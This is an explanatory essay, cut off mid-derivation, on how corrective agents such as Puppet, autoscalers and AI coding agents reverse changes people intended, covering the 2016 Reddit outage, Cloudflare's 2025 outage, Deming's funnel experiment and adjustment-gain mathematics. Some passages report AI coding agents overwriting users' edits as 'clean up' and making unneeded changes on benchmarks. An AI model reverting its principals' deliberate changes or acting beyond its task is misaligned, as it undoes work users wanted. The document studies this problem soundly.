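# How corrective agents come to undo intended changes, and how to prevent it

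## Corrective agents, faults and intended changes

A corrective agent is a person, controller, program or AI system that watches a system and acts to return it to a reference state, which may be a target, a written specification or the system's earlier condition. Examples include a thermostat, software that replaces crashed servers, and an AI coding assistant told to keep a program's tests passing. Such agents can make random fluctuations worse by responding to them, or they can undo a real change that the people they serve wanted. People often confuse these two harms. Most of the theory about the first comes from factory quality control, while much of the evidence about the second comes from software operations and, more recently, tests of AI agents.

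### The Reddit outage of 11 August 2016

In the summer of 2016, engineers at the discussion site Reddit were moving its servers from one part of Amazon's cloud to another. The last piece to move was ZooKeeper, a cluster of machines that held a register of which servers were running. A background program on each server added that server to the register. Another service, the autoscaler, read the register and added servers when traffic rose, removed them when it fell, and replaced any that had failed.

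The engineers planned to move the register without anyone noticing. They did not want the autoscaler interfering while the register was in two places, so they planned to switch it off. Williams (2017), in *Reddit's Architecture*, lists the steps: start a new ZooKeeper cluster, stop the autoscaler, point the program on each server at the new cluster, point the autoscaler there too, and restart it.

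Reddit's engineers had moved about a third of their servers to a new cluster when the autoscaler terminated those servers. Williams, in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, traces the loss to Puppet, a tool that holds each machine's settings to a recorded configuration. On its half-hourly run, Puppet restarted the autoscaler, which was still reading the old register and so classed every server that had moved as unhealthy. According to Reddit's post-mortem, *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, the autoscaler took 16 seconds to terminate them.

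Replacing the servers was easy but slow. Some of them had been caches, which keep copies of frequently read data in memory. The new caches started empty, so the databases behind them received far more traffic than they could handle. According to O'Reilly's *Force Multiplier*, an excerpt from a handbook on running software, the site was down for about ninety minutes and slow for about ninety more.

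Some accounts name the wrong component. The Register reported that Reddit had turned ZooKeeper off and that the package management system (Puppet, in Williams's account) had turned it back on. Confusing ZooKeeper with the autoscaler matters because the autoscaler could terminate machines, while ZooKeeper only held records. Accounts also differ slightly on what triggered Puppet. According to the summary of Reddit's post-mortem, Puppet detected that someone had made a change by hand. According to O'Reilly's version, it detected only that the autoscaler was off. In both versions, Puppet had no information about why the autoscaler had been turned off.

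### The correction loop

Engineers describe this kind of behaviour as a feedback loop. The University of Illinois' *Introduction to Control* gives it three steps: measure the system, compare the measurement with the desired behaviour, and act on the comparison. In a thermostat, the example in Kubernetes' *Controllers*, the dial setting is the reference state, the room temperature is the measurement, and turning the heating on or off is the action. O'Reilly's *Feedback Systems* gives the general rule, which is to apply a change that "counteracts any deviation of the actual output from the reference". This causes problems because the loop, as described, counteracts every deviation without taking into account where it came from.

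Reddit had two such loops, and the first started the second. Puppet checked whether the autoscaler was running, compared the result with a configuration that required it to run, and started it. The autoscaler checked which servers had live entries in the old register, compared the result with a target state in which every server had one, and removed the servers that did not. Both checks were accurate, and each program worked as designed.

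An explanation of what went wrong has to include the people involved. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts and whose wishes decide which changes are wanted. Here the principals were Reddit's engineers. An intended change is one that a principal, or someone a principal has authorised, makes deliberately, as when the autoscaler was switched off. A fault is a departure from the reference state that the principals do not want. Both definitions depend on what the principals want, so the same physical condition can be an intended change in one case and a fault in another. If the autoscaler had stopped by itself on an ordinary day, that would have been a fault, and Puppet would have been right to restart it.

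Reddit's engineers had also wanted the configuration recorded in Puppet, but they had written it down earlier. It conflicted with what they wanted that afternoon, and Puppet had access only to the recorded configuration.

### Over-adjustment and mistaken reversal

Reddit's autoscaler was either on or off, but most systems that people correct have measurements that vary even when nothing has happened. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) divides the causes of this variation into two kinds. Common causes belong to the process itself and produce its routine ups and downs, or noise. A special cause is specific and identifiable, such as a particular worker or machine, and a point outside limits calculated from the process's own output indicates that one exists. Deming, a statistician whose methods Japanese manufacturers had taken up after 1950, warned machine operators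 of two mistakes, adjusting a machine that is better left alone and failing to adjust one that needs it.

A rough formula helps to keep the pieces apart. Write the measurement at time $t$ as

$$x_t = r + w_t + f_t + n_t$$

where $r$ is the reference state, $w_t$ the part of the deviation that the principals want, $f_t$ the part they do not want, and $n_t$ the noise. (Real systems seldom add up this neatly.) An agent that acts on $n_t$ is over-adjusting. Deming later called this tampering and demonstrated it with a funnel and a marble. An agent that removes $w_t$ commits a mistaken reversal. In over-adjustment nothing has changed and the agent responds as if something had. In mistaken reversal something really has changed, the agent has detected it correctly, and the correction is wrong all the same.

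Statistical detection separates noise, $n_t$, from the sum $w_t + f_t$, but it does not separate the intended change $w_t$ from the fault $f_t$. A better detector can therefore stop an agent from over-adjusting to noise while making it reverse intended changes sooner.

Suppose readings from a stable process vary independently and normally around the reference state, and an agent acts only when a reading is more than three standard deviations away from it. The agent will react to noise about once in 370 readings. If a principal deliberately shifts the process by one standard deviation, the agent will take about 44 readings, on average, to detect the shift. If the agent instead applies the same rule to averages of successive groups of four readings, whose standard deviation is half as large, false alarms drop to about one in 1,480 readings, and it detects the deliberate shift after about 25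 on average. Averaging improves the agent on both measures, but it also leads the agent to undo the wanted change sooner.

Reddit is the limiting case, because Puppet could detect without error whether the autoscaler was running. Only the half-hour gap between Puppet's runs protected the engineers' change. More frequent runs would have shortened that protection, though they might by luck have done less damage, since fewer servers would have moved by the time the autoscaler came back.

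Deming's own paper shows how easily a "special cause" can be treated as a fault. One of its charts shows the spread of a product's measurements falling over time. Deming grants that this may be a trend toward greater uniformity, which is what a manufacturer hopes for, but still says that it reveals a special cause the worker must "discover and correct". Looking for the cause is sound advice, but if somebody had improved the process, correcting it would undo the improvement. Elsewhere in the paper he recommends the charts as a way for workers to see whether management's attempts to improve the system have had any effect, in which case a signal is good news. The first mistake he describes, adjusting when it would be better not to, is worded broadly enough to cover mistaken reversal, but his remedy does not cover it. He calls statistical signals "the only rational and economic guide to minimum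 loss", which is defensible for a machine operator facing noise but would not have helped Puppet.

A false report can also lead an agent to correct a fault that doesn't exist, even when its measurements contain no noise. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 200 tasks that required no change to the code, modelled on bug reports about problems that someone has already fixed. Across five models, the agents proposed undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases. This is closer to over-adjustment than to mistaken reversal, because the code already met its reference state and a careful check would have shown that.

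### Three kinds of change

Once an agent has established that something real has changed, what it should do depends on which of three situations it is in.

**An unintended change.** Sometimes a server dies, a part wears out or a file becomes corrupt. No principal chose the change, and reversing it is normally right. Reddit's autoscaler did this for its cache servers as long as the system worked as designed. But a correction can go badly even when the diagnosis is right. Williams describes an earlier episode, in 2011, in which Reddit's application removed any database that seemed to be down from its list of live ones. When the primary database, which was meant to take all new data, dropped off the list, the application treated the next one as the primary and wrote to it instead. That database was only a copy, and the new data disappeared when engineers later rebuilt the copy.

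The agent should leave alone **an intended change with its expected effect**, such as the stopped autoscaler or each server that the engineers had pointed at the new register. Ideally, it should treat the new condition as its reference state for as long as the principals want it. An intended change can later become a fault. Reddit's engineers wanted the autoscaler off during the migration and on again afterwards, so it would have been a fault for it to stay off once the migration was over.

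**An intended change with a harmful side effect.** Here one deliberate act produces both $w_t$ and $f_t$. On 18 November 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database to make access to it more secure. As *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains, a query that built a configuration file for detecting bots then began to return duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size. The software that read the file normally handled about 60 entries and failed when a file exceeded its limit of 200. Because Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, good and bad files alternated every few minutes. The network recovered and then failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack at first. They ended the main outage by stopping production of the file and distributing an earlier version.

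That repair targeted the broken file. An agent that reversed the latest change might also have stopped the errors, but it would have undone the security work too. An agent that did nothing because a principal had clearly intended the change would have left a large part of the web unreachable. Knowing that a change was deliberate tells an agent that somebody wanted it, but not that they wanted all of its effects.

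Reddit had made this kind of change a few months before the autoscaler outage, and in that case a corrective mechanism produced the side effect. Early in 2016, a news event drew so many comments to one discussion that it slowed the site, and engineers moved that discussion into its own processing queue. New comments were then processed ahead of older ones still waiting in the main queue, so replies arrived before the comments they replied to. Software meant to repair such gaps requested a fresh computation of the whole discussion on each page view. The requests filled the memory of the machine that managed all of Reddit's queues, and voting, commenting and posting stopped across the site. Moving the discussion was reasonable, but the repair software caused harm because it had no limit on how often it could request the same repair.

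Changes of this third kind are common enough for researchers to build them into tests. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, cite an earlier finding that code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of the serious incidents at one large cloud service. Their test puts AI agents in charge of live software and injects faults continuously. Some of these faults are defects in otherwise plausible code changes that have passed routine checks. An agent may roll the change back, alter the configuration or write a further fix. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. A repair counts once the symptoms clear, so a rollback that discards the useful part of a change earns the same credit as a fix that keeps it. That may be a fair rule during a serious incident, but it means that a high score would be little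 evidence that an agent avoids mistaken reversals.

### Leaving a fault alone

An agent that never corrected anything would never reverse an intended change, but it would be useless. If Reddit's engineers had finished their migration and forgotten to restart the autoscaler, a version of Puppet that never reversed manual changes would have left it off, and it would still have been off when traffic surged. Leaving $f_t$ in place is Deming's second mistake, and any rule against mistaken reversal tends to make that mistake more common.

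AI coding agents are pulled both towards reverting changes and towards leaving them alone, because they often share files with the person they work for. A user complained in the developer forum post *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* that OpenAI's coding agent had restored, as "clean up", files the user edited while it was working. This is one person's report, but the prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* addresses the same problem at some length. It tells the agent not to revert changes it didn't make unless asked, on the ground that the user made them, and to stop and ask if unexpected changes appear during its work. That assumption about who made the changes will sometimes be wrong, since another program may have made them.

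In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how coding agents perform when a user's change needs correcting. User changes are common, appearing in 59% of the real coding sessions they examined. While agents worked on standard repair tasks, they inserted a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the task and was attributed to the user. Success rates across nine models fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Harmless edits, tested on seven of the models as a control, made almost no difference (0.1 points), so interruption by itself does not explain the loss.

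The researchers examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without the edit. In 63.3% of those failures, the agent had kept the user's conflicting code. Because this figure covers only selected failures, it does not measure how often agents defer overall. The users were also simulated, so nobody could ask them what they really wanted, and the tests decided that in advance. Results differed between models. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures, but in 37.9% it replaced the code with something that was also wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest training agents on a mix of helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, so that an agent "neither accepts every user edit nor reverts it automatically".

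## Deciding whether and how much to adjust a noisy process

When a measurement fluctuates, an agent has to work out whether anything has changed before it can ask whether anyone wanted the change. Suppose for now that nobody is altering the process on purpose. If a reading misses the target, the agent must decide whether to correct for it and by how much. That depends on whether the reading helps predict the next one. Specialists in quality control and in automatic control have often given opposite advice, largely because they had different processes in mind.

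### The funnel experiment

Deming taught the case against adjustment with a funnel, a marble and a sheet of paper. The Deming Institute credits him with devising the demonstration, but according to Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, Deming himself credited Lloyd Nelson, director of statistical methods at the Nashua Corporation. A stand holds the funnel above a target drawn on the paper. Someone drops the marble through it, marks where the marble comes to rest, and repeats this many times. The marble rolls a little differently each time, so the marks scatter around the target. Between drops the person follows one of four rules, which Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, states in symbols. In words they are:

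- **Rule 1.** Leave the funnel where it is.
- **Rule 2.** Measure how far the last marble landed from the target, and move the funnel that far in the opposite direction from its present position.
- **Rule 3.** Measure the same miss, but set the funnel that far on the opposite side of the target, ignoring where the funnel was before.
- **Rule 4.** Set the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed.

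Most people would call rule 2 common sense. Georgantzas and Orsini give the example of people who walk into a conference room, feel too hot or too cold, and reset the thermostat based on that one impression. They compare rule 3 to an arms race, in which each side responds to the other's last move. A workshop follows rule 4 when each new employee learns the job from the previous one. So does an operator, in Olsen's example, who tries to match the colour of each batch to the batch before it.

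The table shows ten drops along a line, with the target at zero and positive distances to the right. The noise is where each marble lands relative to the funnel. The ten noise values are invented and are the same for all four rules.

| Drop | Noise (same as rule 1) | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
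| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | −2 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | −1 | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| 10 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean squared miss | 2.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 |

In an example of rule 2, the first marble lands 1 to the right of the target, so the funnel moves to −1. The second has noise of 2 and lands at 1, so the funnel moves left by 1 more, to −2. The third has noise of −1 and lands at −3. If nobody had moved the funnel, that marble would have missed by 1.

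A little algebra gives the long-run results. The funnel's position at drop $t$ is $a_t$, and the noise is $e_t$ (called $n_t$ in the earlier formula, but renamed here because $n$ will denote a count). The noise has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and is independent across drops. The marble lands at $x_t = a_t + e_t$.

Under rule 1 the funnel stays at zero, so $x_t = e_t$ and the variance is $s^2$.

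Under rule 2 the new position is $a_{t+1} = a_t - x_t = -e_t$, which is the last noise value with its sign reversed. The next marble therefore lands at

$$x_{t+1} = e_{t+1} - e_t$$

and, because the two terms are independent, its variance is $2s^2$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, an increase of 41%. The damage stops there, since each move of the funnel also cancels the one before it.

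Under rule 3, $a_{t+1} = -x_t$, so

$$x_{t+1} = e_{t+1} - x_t = e_{t+1} - e_t + e_{t-1} - \dots$$

Drop number $t$ is a sum of $t$ independent terms with alternating signs, and its variance is $ts^2$. The marble swings from one side of the target to the other, and the swings tend to widen. Rule 4 gives $x_{t+1} = x_t + e_{t+1}$, which is the same sum without the alternating signs. The variance is again $ts^2$, but the marble gradually wanders away from the target. By the hundredth drop, the standard deviation under either rule is ten times that of an untouched funnel.

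*The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) reports from earlier work that rule 3 gives about three times as much spread as rule 4. This is true for long runs if spread is measured around each run's own average, but not if it is measured around the target, where both variances are $ts^2$. Under rule 4 the average drifts with the marbles, so measuring around it leaves out about two-thirds of the variance. Under rule 3 the average stays near the target, so almost nothing is left out. An agent that judges its performance against its own recent average would therefore miss most of the harm done by copying the last result.

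### Correcting part of the error

Rule 2 corrects the whole of every miss. A more cautious agent corrects only a fraction of it, the gain $g$, so that

$$a_{t+1} = a_t - g x_t = (1-g)a_t - g e_t.$$

Once this has been running for a while, the setting has a steady variance $V$. The present setting is independent of the present noise, so $V = (1-g)^2V + g^2s^2$, which gives $V = gs^2/(2-g)$. Adding the noise of the next reading gives the variance of the output:

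$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = s^2 + \frac{g s^2}{2-g} = \frac{2s^2}{2-g}.$$

A gain of 0.2 raises the variance by 11%, a gain of 0.5 raises it by 33%, and a gain of 1 doubles it, as under rule 2. At a gain of 1.5 the variance is four times $s^2$, and it grows without limit as the gain approaches 2. Hardt (2008) shows the same curve in the MIT lecture course *Control of Manufacturing Processes* and reads off a variance ratio of about 2.2 at a gain of 1, slightly above the exact value of 2.

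Any positive gain does harm on a stable process that is already centred. Some harm can be worth accepting because the process may not be centred. A correction with gain $g$ leaves a fraction $1-g$ of any constant offset. A gain of 1 removes the offset at the next reading, a gain of 0.5 takes four readings to remove at least 90% of it, and a gain of 0.2 takes eleven. Gains above 1 overshoot. In Hardt's simulation, a gain of 1.5 took about eight cycles to settle, the same as a gain of 0.5, and a gain of 2 never settled.

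An agent can also wait, take $n$ readings without touching anything, and make a single adjustment based on their mean. If the process is off by a constant amount $\mu$, the mean of the readings is $\mu$ plus the average of $n$ noise values. Subtracting it removes $\mu$ entirely but introduces an error of its own with variance $s^2/n$. The mean squared miss changes from $s^2 + \mu^2$ to

$$s^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

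The adjustment is worthwhile if $\mu$ is larger than $s/\sqrt{n}$, the standard error of the mean. With one reading, the agent risks doubling the variance to remove the offset. With 25 readings, the increase is 4%. Repeating the procedure after each fresh batch of $n$ does not increase the variance further, because each new adjustment cancels the error left by the previous one. Adjusting after every reading with a steady gain of 0.2 adds one-ninth to the variance, the same as re-centring on the mean of nine readings. For the same added variance, the batch method requires less frequent intervention but leaves an offset in place while the agent collects the batch.

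All of this assumes that the agent has the latest reading when it acts. If every reading arrives one step late, the formula changes, and the gain must stay below 1, rather than 2, to keep the process stable. A gain of 0.5 then raises the variance by 60% instead of 33%. Full correction, which doubles the variance of a stable process when readings arrive on time, now produces swings that grow without limit.

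### MacGregor's objection: processes that drift

The funnel moves only when somebody moves it. This makes the experiment easy to analyse, but it also guarantees that rule 1 will perform best, because no part of the last miss can be usefully corrected. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (1990), the chemical engineer John MacGregor accepted that active control sometimes increases variance, but wrote that such situations "do not often occur in the continuous process industries", where active control had given excellent results for decades.

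His objection is hard to answer for any process in which disturbances last. If a refinery takes in a heavy batch of crude oil, it affects the readings for several hours. An operator who refuses to act on a single reading will keep making the wrong product, even though they could predict much of the error from the readings they already have. Deming's rule 1 is the best policy only if the errors are unpredictable.

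*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes such a process at General Electric. A plant made a polymer in batches, and its staff added catalyst to bring each batch to a target viscosity. Some of each batch stayed in the reactor and mixed with the next, the plant recycled its solvents, and all five reactors drew on the same stores of raw material. As a result, a batch that came out too thick tended to be followed by another. The researchers split the variation in one reactor into a wandering part, in which about 86% of any deviation carried over to the next batch, and a random part that included measurement error.

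Their estimates imply that viscosity would have had a standard deviation of about 4.7 units with the catalyst held fixed. The best possible feedback would reduce that to 2.8, removing nearly two-thirds of the variance, provided the laboratory had reported on one batch before the next began. Whether feedback can help depends on whether past deviations can be used to predict the next one. It helped here even though the polymer process, as Vander Wiel and colleagues modelled it, was stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stayed the same over time. This corrects a common way of putting MacGregor's point, which Singer and Ben-Gal summarise as saying that leaving a process alone is right only if it is stationary.

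For processes that do drift away for good, control engineers often use a model called an integrated moving average. Without any adjustment, the process follows

$$z_t - z_{t-1} = e_t - \theta e_{t-1},$$

where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Each shock $e_t$ affects the current reading in full, and a fraction $1-\theta$ of it stays in the process permanently. If $\theta = 1$, nothing stays and the process is the untouched funnel. If $\theta = 0$, everything stays and the process is a random walk.

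Now let an agent correct this process with gain $g$, and write $f = 1-g$ for the fraction of each deviation that it leaves alone. (This $f$ has nothing to do with the fault $f_t$.) The output obeys

$$x_t = f x_{t-1} + e_t - \theta e_{t-1},$$

and its variance works out as

$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = s^2\left(1 + \frac{(f-\theta)^2}{1-f^2}\right).$$

The fraction on the right measures the extra variance caused by using the wrong gain. It is zero when $f = \theta$, so the best gain is $1-\theta$, and the agent should correct exactly the part of each shock that will persist. When $\theta = 1$, the formula reduces to $2s^2/(2-g)$ and the best gain is zero, so Deming's advice is a special case.

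The table gives the output variance as a multiple of $s^2$ for a stable process and for one with $\theta = 0.8$, in which a fifth of each shock persists.

| Gain | Stable process | Drifting process, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | grows without limit |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.64 |

Rule 2, which corrects the whole of each deviation, is still a poor rule on the drifting process because it raises the variance 64% above the lowest an agent can achieve. But leaving the process alone is eventually worse. If the process starts on target and nobody adjusts it, its variance passes $1.64s^2$ after 17 readings and reaches about $5s^2$ by the hundredth.

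In the row for a gain of 0.1, which is half the gain that would suit the drifting process, the result is only about 5% worse than with the best gain for either process. No other gain has a smaller worst case across the two. A small gain is therefore a sensible default for someone who does not know which kind of process they have, whereas a gain of zero is safe only for someone who is sure that the process is stable.

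Hardt and a student, George Su, tested both cases on real machines. One machine bent strips of sheet metal, and the error in each strip had little to do with the error in the last. The other moulded plastic rings, and its errors carried over because an injection mould is a heavy block of metal that takes several cycles to reach a new temperature. On each machine, a controller measured every part and adjusted the settings before the next one was made. This raised the variance on the bending machine by about as much as the theory predicted, but cut it to 0.4 of its former value on the moulding machine. Feedback still helped in bending when Su introduced metal of a different thickness, returning the angle to target within two parts.

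An agent can tell from its own record that its gain is wrong. Successive misses tend to fall on opposite sides of the target if the gain is too high and on the same side if it is too low. At the best gain they are uncorrelated. On a stable process the correlation between one reading and the next is $-g/2$, so an agent following rule 2 will see a correlation of about −0.5. To find out whether a process drifts, one can look for correlation in data recorded with the controls untouched. Hardt suggests the cruder test of turning the controller on and seeing whether the variance goes down.

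Feedback is not necessarily the best remedy for drift. MacGregor himself wrote in 1988 that control strategies might be seen as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level" (quoted by Vander Wiel and colleagues). A controller that compensates for a leaking valve keeps the product on target, so nobody has a reason to fix the valve. Vander Wiel and colleagues propose compensating for whatever is predictable and monitoring the controlled process with a statistical chart to catch the rest. They add that some causes of drift are worth keeping. For example, mixing raw materials in large tanks makes successive batches alike, as intended, but also makes errors persist from one batch to the next.

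### Control charts and deadbands

An agent can wait for a reading that stands out instead of responding to every one. The control chart is the classic way to define which readings stand out. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first one in a May 1924 memorandum. According to *Exponentially weighted moving average and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control*, he was responding to managers at a Western Electric plant who had noticed that adjusting their processes often made matters worse.

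Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, gives the calculation for readings taken one at a time. Take the average $\bar{x}$ of the readings and the average $\overline{MR}$ of the moving ranges, the absolute differences between each reading and the one before. For independent, normally distributed readings, the average moving range is 1.128 times the standard deviation, so limits three standard deviations either side of the average are

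$$\bar{x} \pm \frac{3}{1.128}\overline{MR} = \bar{x} \pm 2.66\,\overline{MR}.$$

Estimating noise from the differences between neighbouring readings keeps a slow drift from inflating the estimate, but the estimate will be too high if someone is already over-adjusting. Under rule 2, neighbouring readings differ so much that the limits are 73% wider than those of the untouched process, although the true standard deviation is only 41% higher. Limits calculated from a badly controlled process can therefore make the bad control look normal.

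A chart like this rarely disturbs a stable process, but it is slow. It takes about 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and during that time the mean squared miss is $2s^2$, the same as under rule 2. The chart also doesn't determine the size of the correction. If the process is on target and the chart gives a false alarm, an agent that corrects the whole deviation will move the process more than three standard deviations off target. A signal on a control chart is a reason to look for a cause. Choosing an adjustment requires an estimate of the current process mean, and a single extreme reading is a poor estimate.

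The General Electric plant used a chart to decide on adjustments. When a reactor's viscosity crossed a limit, staff changed the catalyst by one gallon. Otherwise, they made no change. The fixed step prevented huge corrections, but it also meant they ignored most of the predictable error between signals.

Charts of this kind treat adjustment as a question of evidence, but it can also be a question of cost, as when every adjustment stops a machine or gives a patient another injection. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, list costs, the disturbance and the way the process responds among the factors that determine the best scheme. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, revisit a solution that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published in 1963. Box and Jenkins assumed a process that drifts as an integrated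 moving average, a fixed cost $C$ for each adjustment whatever its size, and a cost for being off target that rises with the square of the deviation. Under these assumptions, the best policy is a deadband, a zone around the target within which the agent does nothing.

The agent forecasts the next deviation using a weighted average that gives weight $1-\theta$ to the latest reading and $\theta$ to the previous forecast. It compares this forecast, rather than the raw reading, with the band. The agent waits as long as the forecast stays within a distance $L$ of the target. When the forecast crosses the edge of the band, the agent corrects the full forecast deviation, and the cycle starts again. This resembles a control chart, except that the costs determine the width of the band.

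An approximation shows the trade. Between adjustments the forecast moves as a random walk with steps of standard deviation $(1-\theta)s$, so it takes about $L^2/[(1-\theta)^2s^2]$ readings to reach the edge. Meanwhile, being off target adds about $L^2/6$ to the variance. If $c$ is the cost of one unit of squared deviation, the average cost per reading is

$$c\left(s^2 + \frac{L^2}{6}\right) + \frac{C(1-\theta)^2s^2}{L^2},$$

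which is smallest when

$$L = \left(\frac{6C(1-\theta)^2s^2}{c}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The best band's width grows with the fourth root of the adjustment cost, so the cost has to rise sixteenfold before the width doubles. A rough estimate of the costs is therefore usually enough. Del Castillo and Göb point out that one can choose a band without stating any costs, by comparing how often each width would require an adjustment and how much variance it would allow.

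With $\theta = 0.8$ again and a band of one standard deviation either side of the target, the approximation gives 25 readings between adjustments and a variance of $1.17s^2$. This width is about right if an adjustment does as much harm as the ordinary noise in four readings. Allowing for forecasts that jump past the edge of the band raises the figures to about 31 readings and $1.2s^2$. So the agent acts about one-thirtieth as often as one that adjusts at every reading, and its variance is 20% higher. If the process is in fact stable, the band does little harm, because its edge is then three standard deviations of the forecast from the target and a false alarm occurs less than once in 500 readings. A deliberate shift that carries the forecast over the edge would be corrected like any other.

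If adjustments cost nothing, the best deadband for a drifting process has zero width. Inaccurate adjustments are the one exception, and it matters for real equipment. Del Castillo and Göb cite work showing that a nonzero deadband is best in this case because each adjustment adds its own noise. They also cite a result for production runs of fixed length, where the band should widen as the end approaches because there is less time left to benefit from a correction.

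Lowering the gain is an alternative to acting less often. Box found that schemes designed to minimize output variance can require excessive adjustment, and that accepting a slightly higher output variance can bring a very large reduction in adjustment. In the drifting process with $\theta = 0.8$, for example, halving the gain from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the output variance by 5% and cuts the variance of the adjustments by nearly three-quarters. A low gain suits an agent whose actions take little effort but are disruptive if large. A deadband is better if every action uses resources or causes disruption, regardless of its size.

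### How people adjust

Shraim, who teaches engineering at Ohio University, asked students to fire a ball from a small catapult. A team of three first fired it without changing any settings. Shraim then told them to hit a target at 80 inches and let them adjust the rubber band, the elevation and other settings. The gap between the control limits rose from 11.1 inches to 28.1 inches. In a third round, the team again left the settings alone, but held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time. The gap fell to 8.9 inches.

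The students did move their average about an inch closer to the target, from 82.1 inches to 78.9, but with far more scatter. The scatter was also worse than rule 2 would produce. Shraim's limits are calculated from moving ranges, which rule 2 would widen by a factor of 1.73, but these widened by a factor of 2.5. If the adjustments were otherwise precise, that corresponds to a gain of about 1.5. Just as likely, the students did not know how far each setting would move the ball. This was a classroom demonstration with one team and no random ordering, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

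People who underestimate how much their adjustments affect a process can overcorrect it. Operators at the General Electric plant used a rule of thumb that one more gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by 0.75 units. Vander Wiel and colleagues first estimated the true effect at about 1.1 units, then at 1.5 after combining several data sets. An operator who used the rule to correct an entire deviation would have been working with a gain of about 1.45 on the first estimate and 2 on the second. At a gain of 2, corrections stop settling down. The estimates were imprecise, however, and the plant's one-gallon steps kept operators from following the rule that far.

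In a lecture, Hardt recalled a study by a Harvard Business School professor who suspected that the operators of a large mineral-processing plant were adjusting it in response to noise. With management's agreement, the controls were disconnected without the operators' knowledge. The operators kept typing in new settings, which had no effect, and the variance of the output went down. This is close to an ideal experiment, because it removed the adjustments and left everything else in place. But the account is secondhand and Hardt gave no figures, which makes it weaker evidence.

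In a laboratory study, *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) asked people to detect a change from noisy evidence. Participants saw ten balls drawn one at a time, at first from an urn with mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a chance that the experiment would switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. The researchers varied that chance from about 2% to 20%, and varied the urns from a 60–40 mix of colours to a 90–10 mix. Participants knew both the chance of a switch and the mix of colours, so Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gave a correct answer for every draw.

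In the first study, 40 people stated the probability that the switch had already happened. They under-reacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings. After a blue ball, the typical estimate rose by about 8 percentage points, but by Bayes' rule it should have risen by 16. People's reactions barely differed between settings. The shortfall was greatest where switches were common and the urns very different, and close to its smallest where switches were rare and the urns similar. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people attend to the signal in front of them and give too little weight to the system that produced it.

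A second study showed 32 students sequences chosen so that Bayes' rule gave nearly the same final probability in every setting. The students still over-reacted most in stable settings with noisy signals and under-reacted most in unstable settings with clear signals.

In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, earning nine cents per correct answer. They changed their predictions on 16.1% of draws, compared with 11.3% for someone following Bayes' rule, and were right 64% of the time rather than 69%. In the most stable and noisy setting, they first bet on blue when the chance that the urn had switched was only 11% on average, but in the most unstable and precise setting they waited until it was 90%. The 11% figure probably overstates how readily they believed in a switch. People predicting a random sequence often vary their guesses to match the mix of colours, so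 a student might bet on blue while still thinking that the urn was red. The same pattern appeared in the second study, where participants gave probabilities directly, so this habit can't explain all of it.

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner. Participants again over-reacted when signals were noisy and the setting was stable, and under-reacted when signals were clear and the setting was unstable. Experience helps only a little. In Massey and Wu's first study, participants learned after each series whether and when the urn had switched. Most of their improvement came in the first quarter of the session, and the neglect persisted to the end.

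These experiments measured beliefs, and people's answers did not affect the urn, so the results do not show how much people would adjust a machine. They also support a claim only about relative reactions. People over-reacted overall in one study and under-reacted overall in another, and Massey and Wu's hypothesis does not predict which will happen. But the pattern matches what the variance formulas would predict for somebody who uses much the same gain on every process. Correcting half of every deviation is too much on a stable process, where the right gain is 0, and too little on a random walk, where the right gain is 1, and it raises the variance by a third in both cases. A designer who sets an agent's gain by intuition could make the same error, and an estimate of $\theta$ from a stretch of data recorded without adjustments is a better guide.

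## Telling an intended change from a fault

In most real systems, people sometimes change the process on purpose, so an agent can reverse changes its principals wanted even when its gain is well chosen and its control limits are correct.

### Why readings cannot settle the matter

Suppose a principal turns a dial that raises a process's output by an amount $d$. From then on the readings are

$$x_t = r + d + n_t,$$

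where $r$ is the reference state and $n_t$ the noise. Now suppose that nobody touches the dial, but a worn part raises the output by the same amount. The formula for the readings is the same, so any sequence of readings is exactly as probable in one case as in the other. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a fault once the agent has seen the readings $x$:

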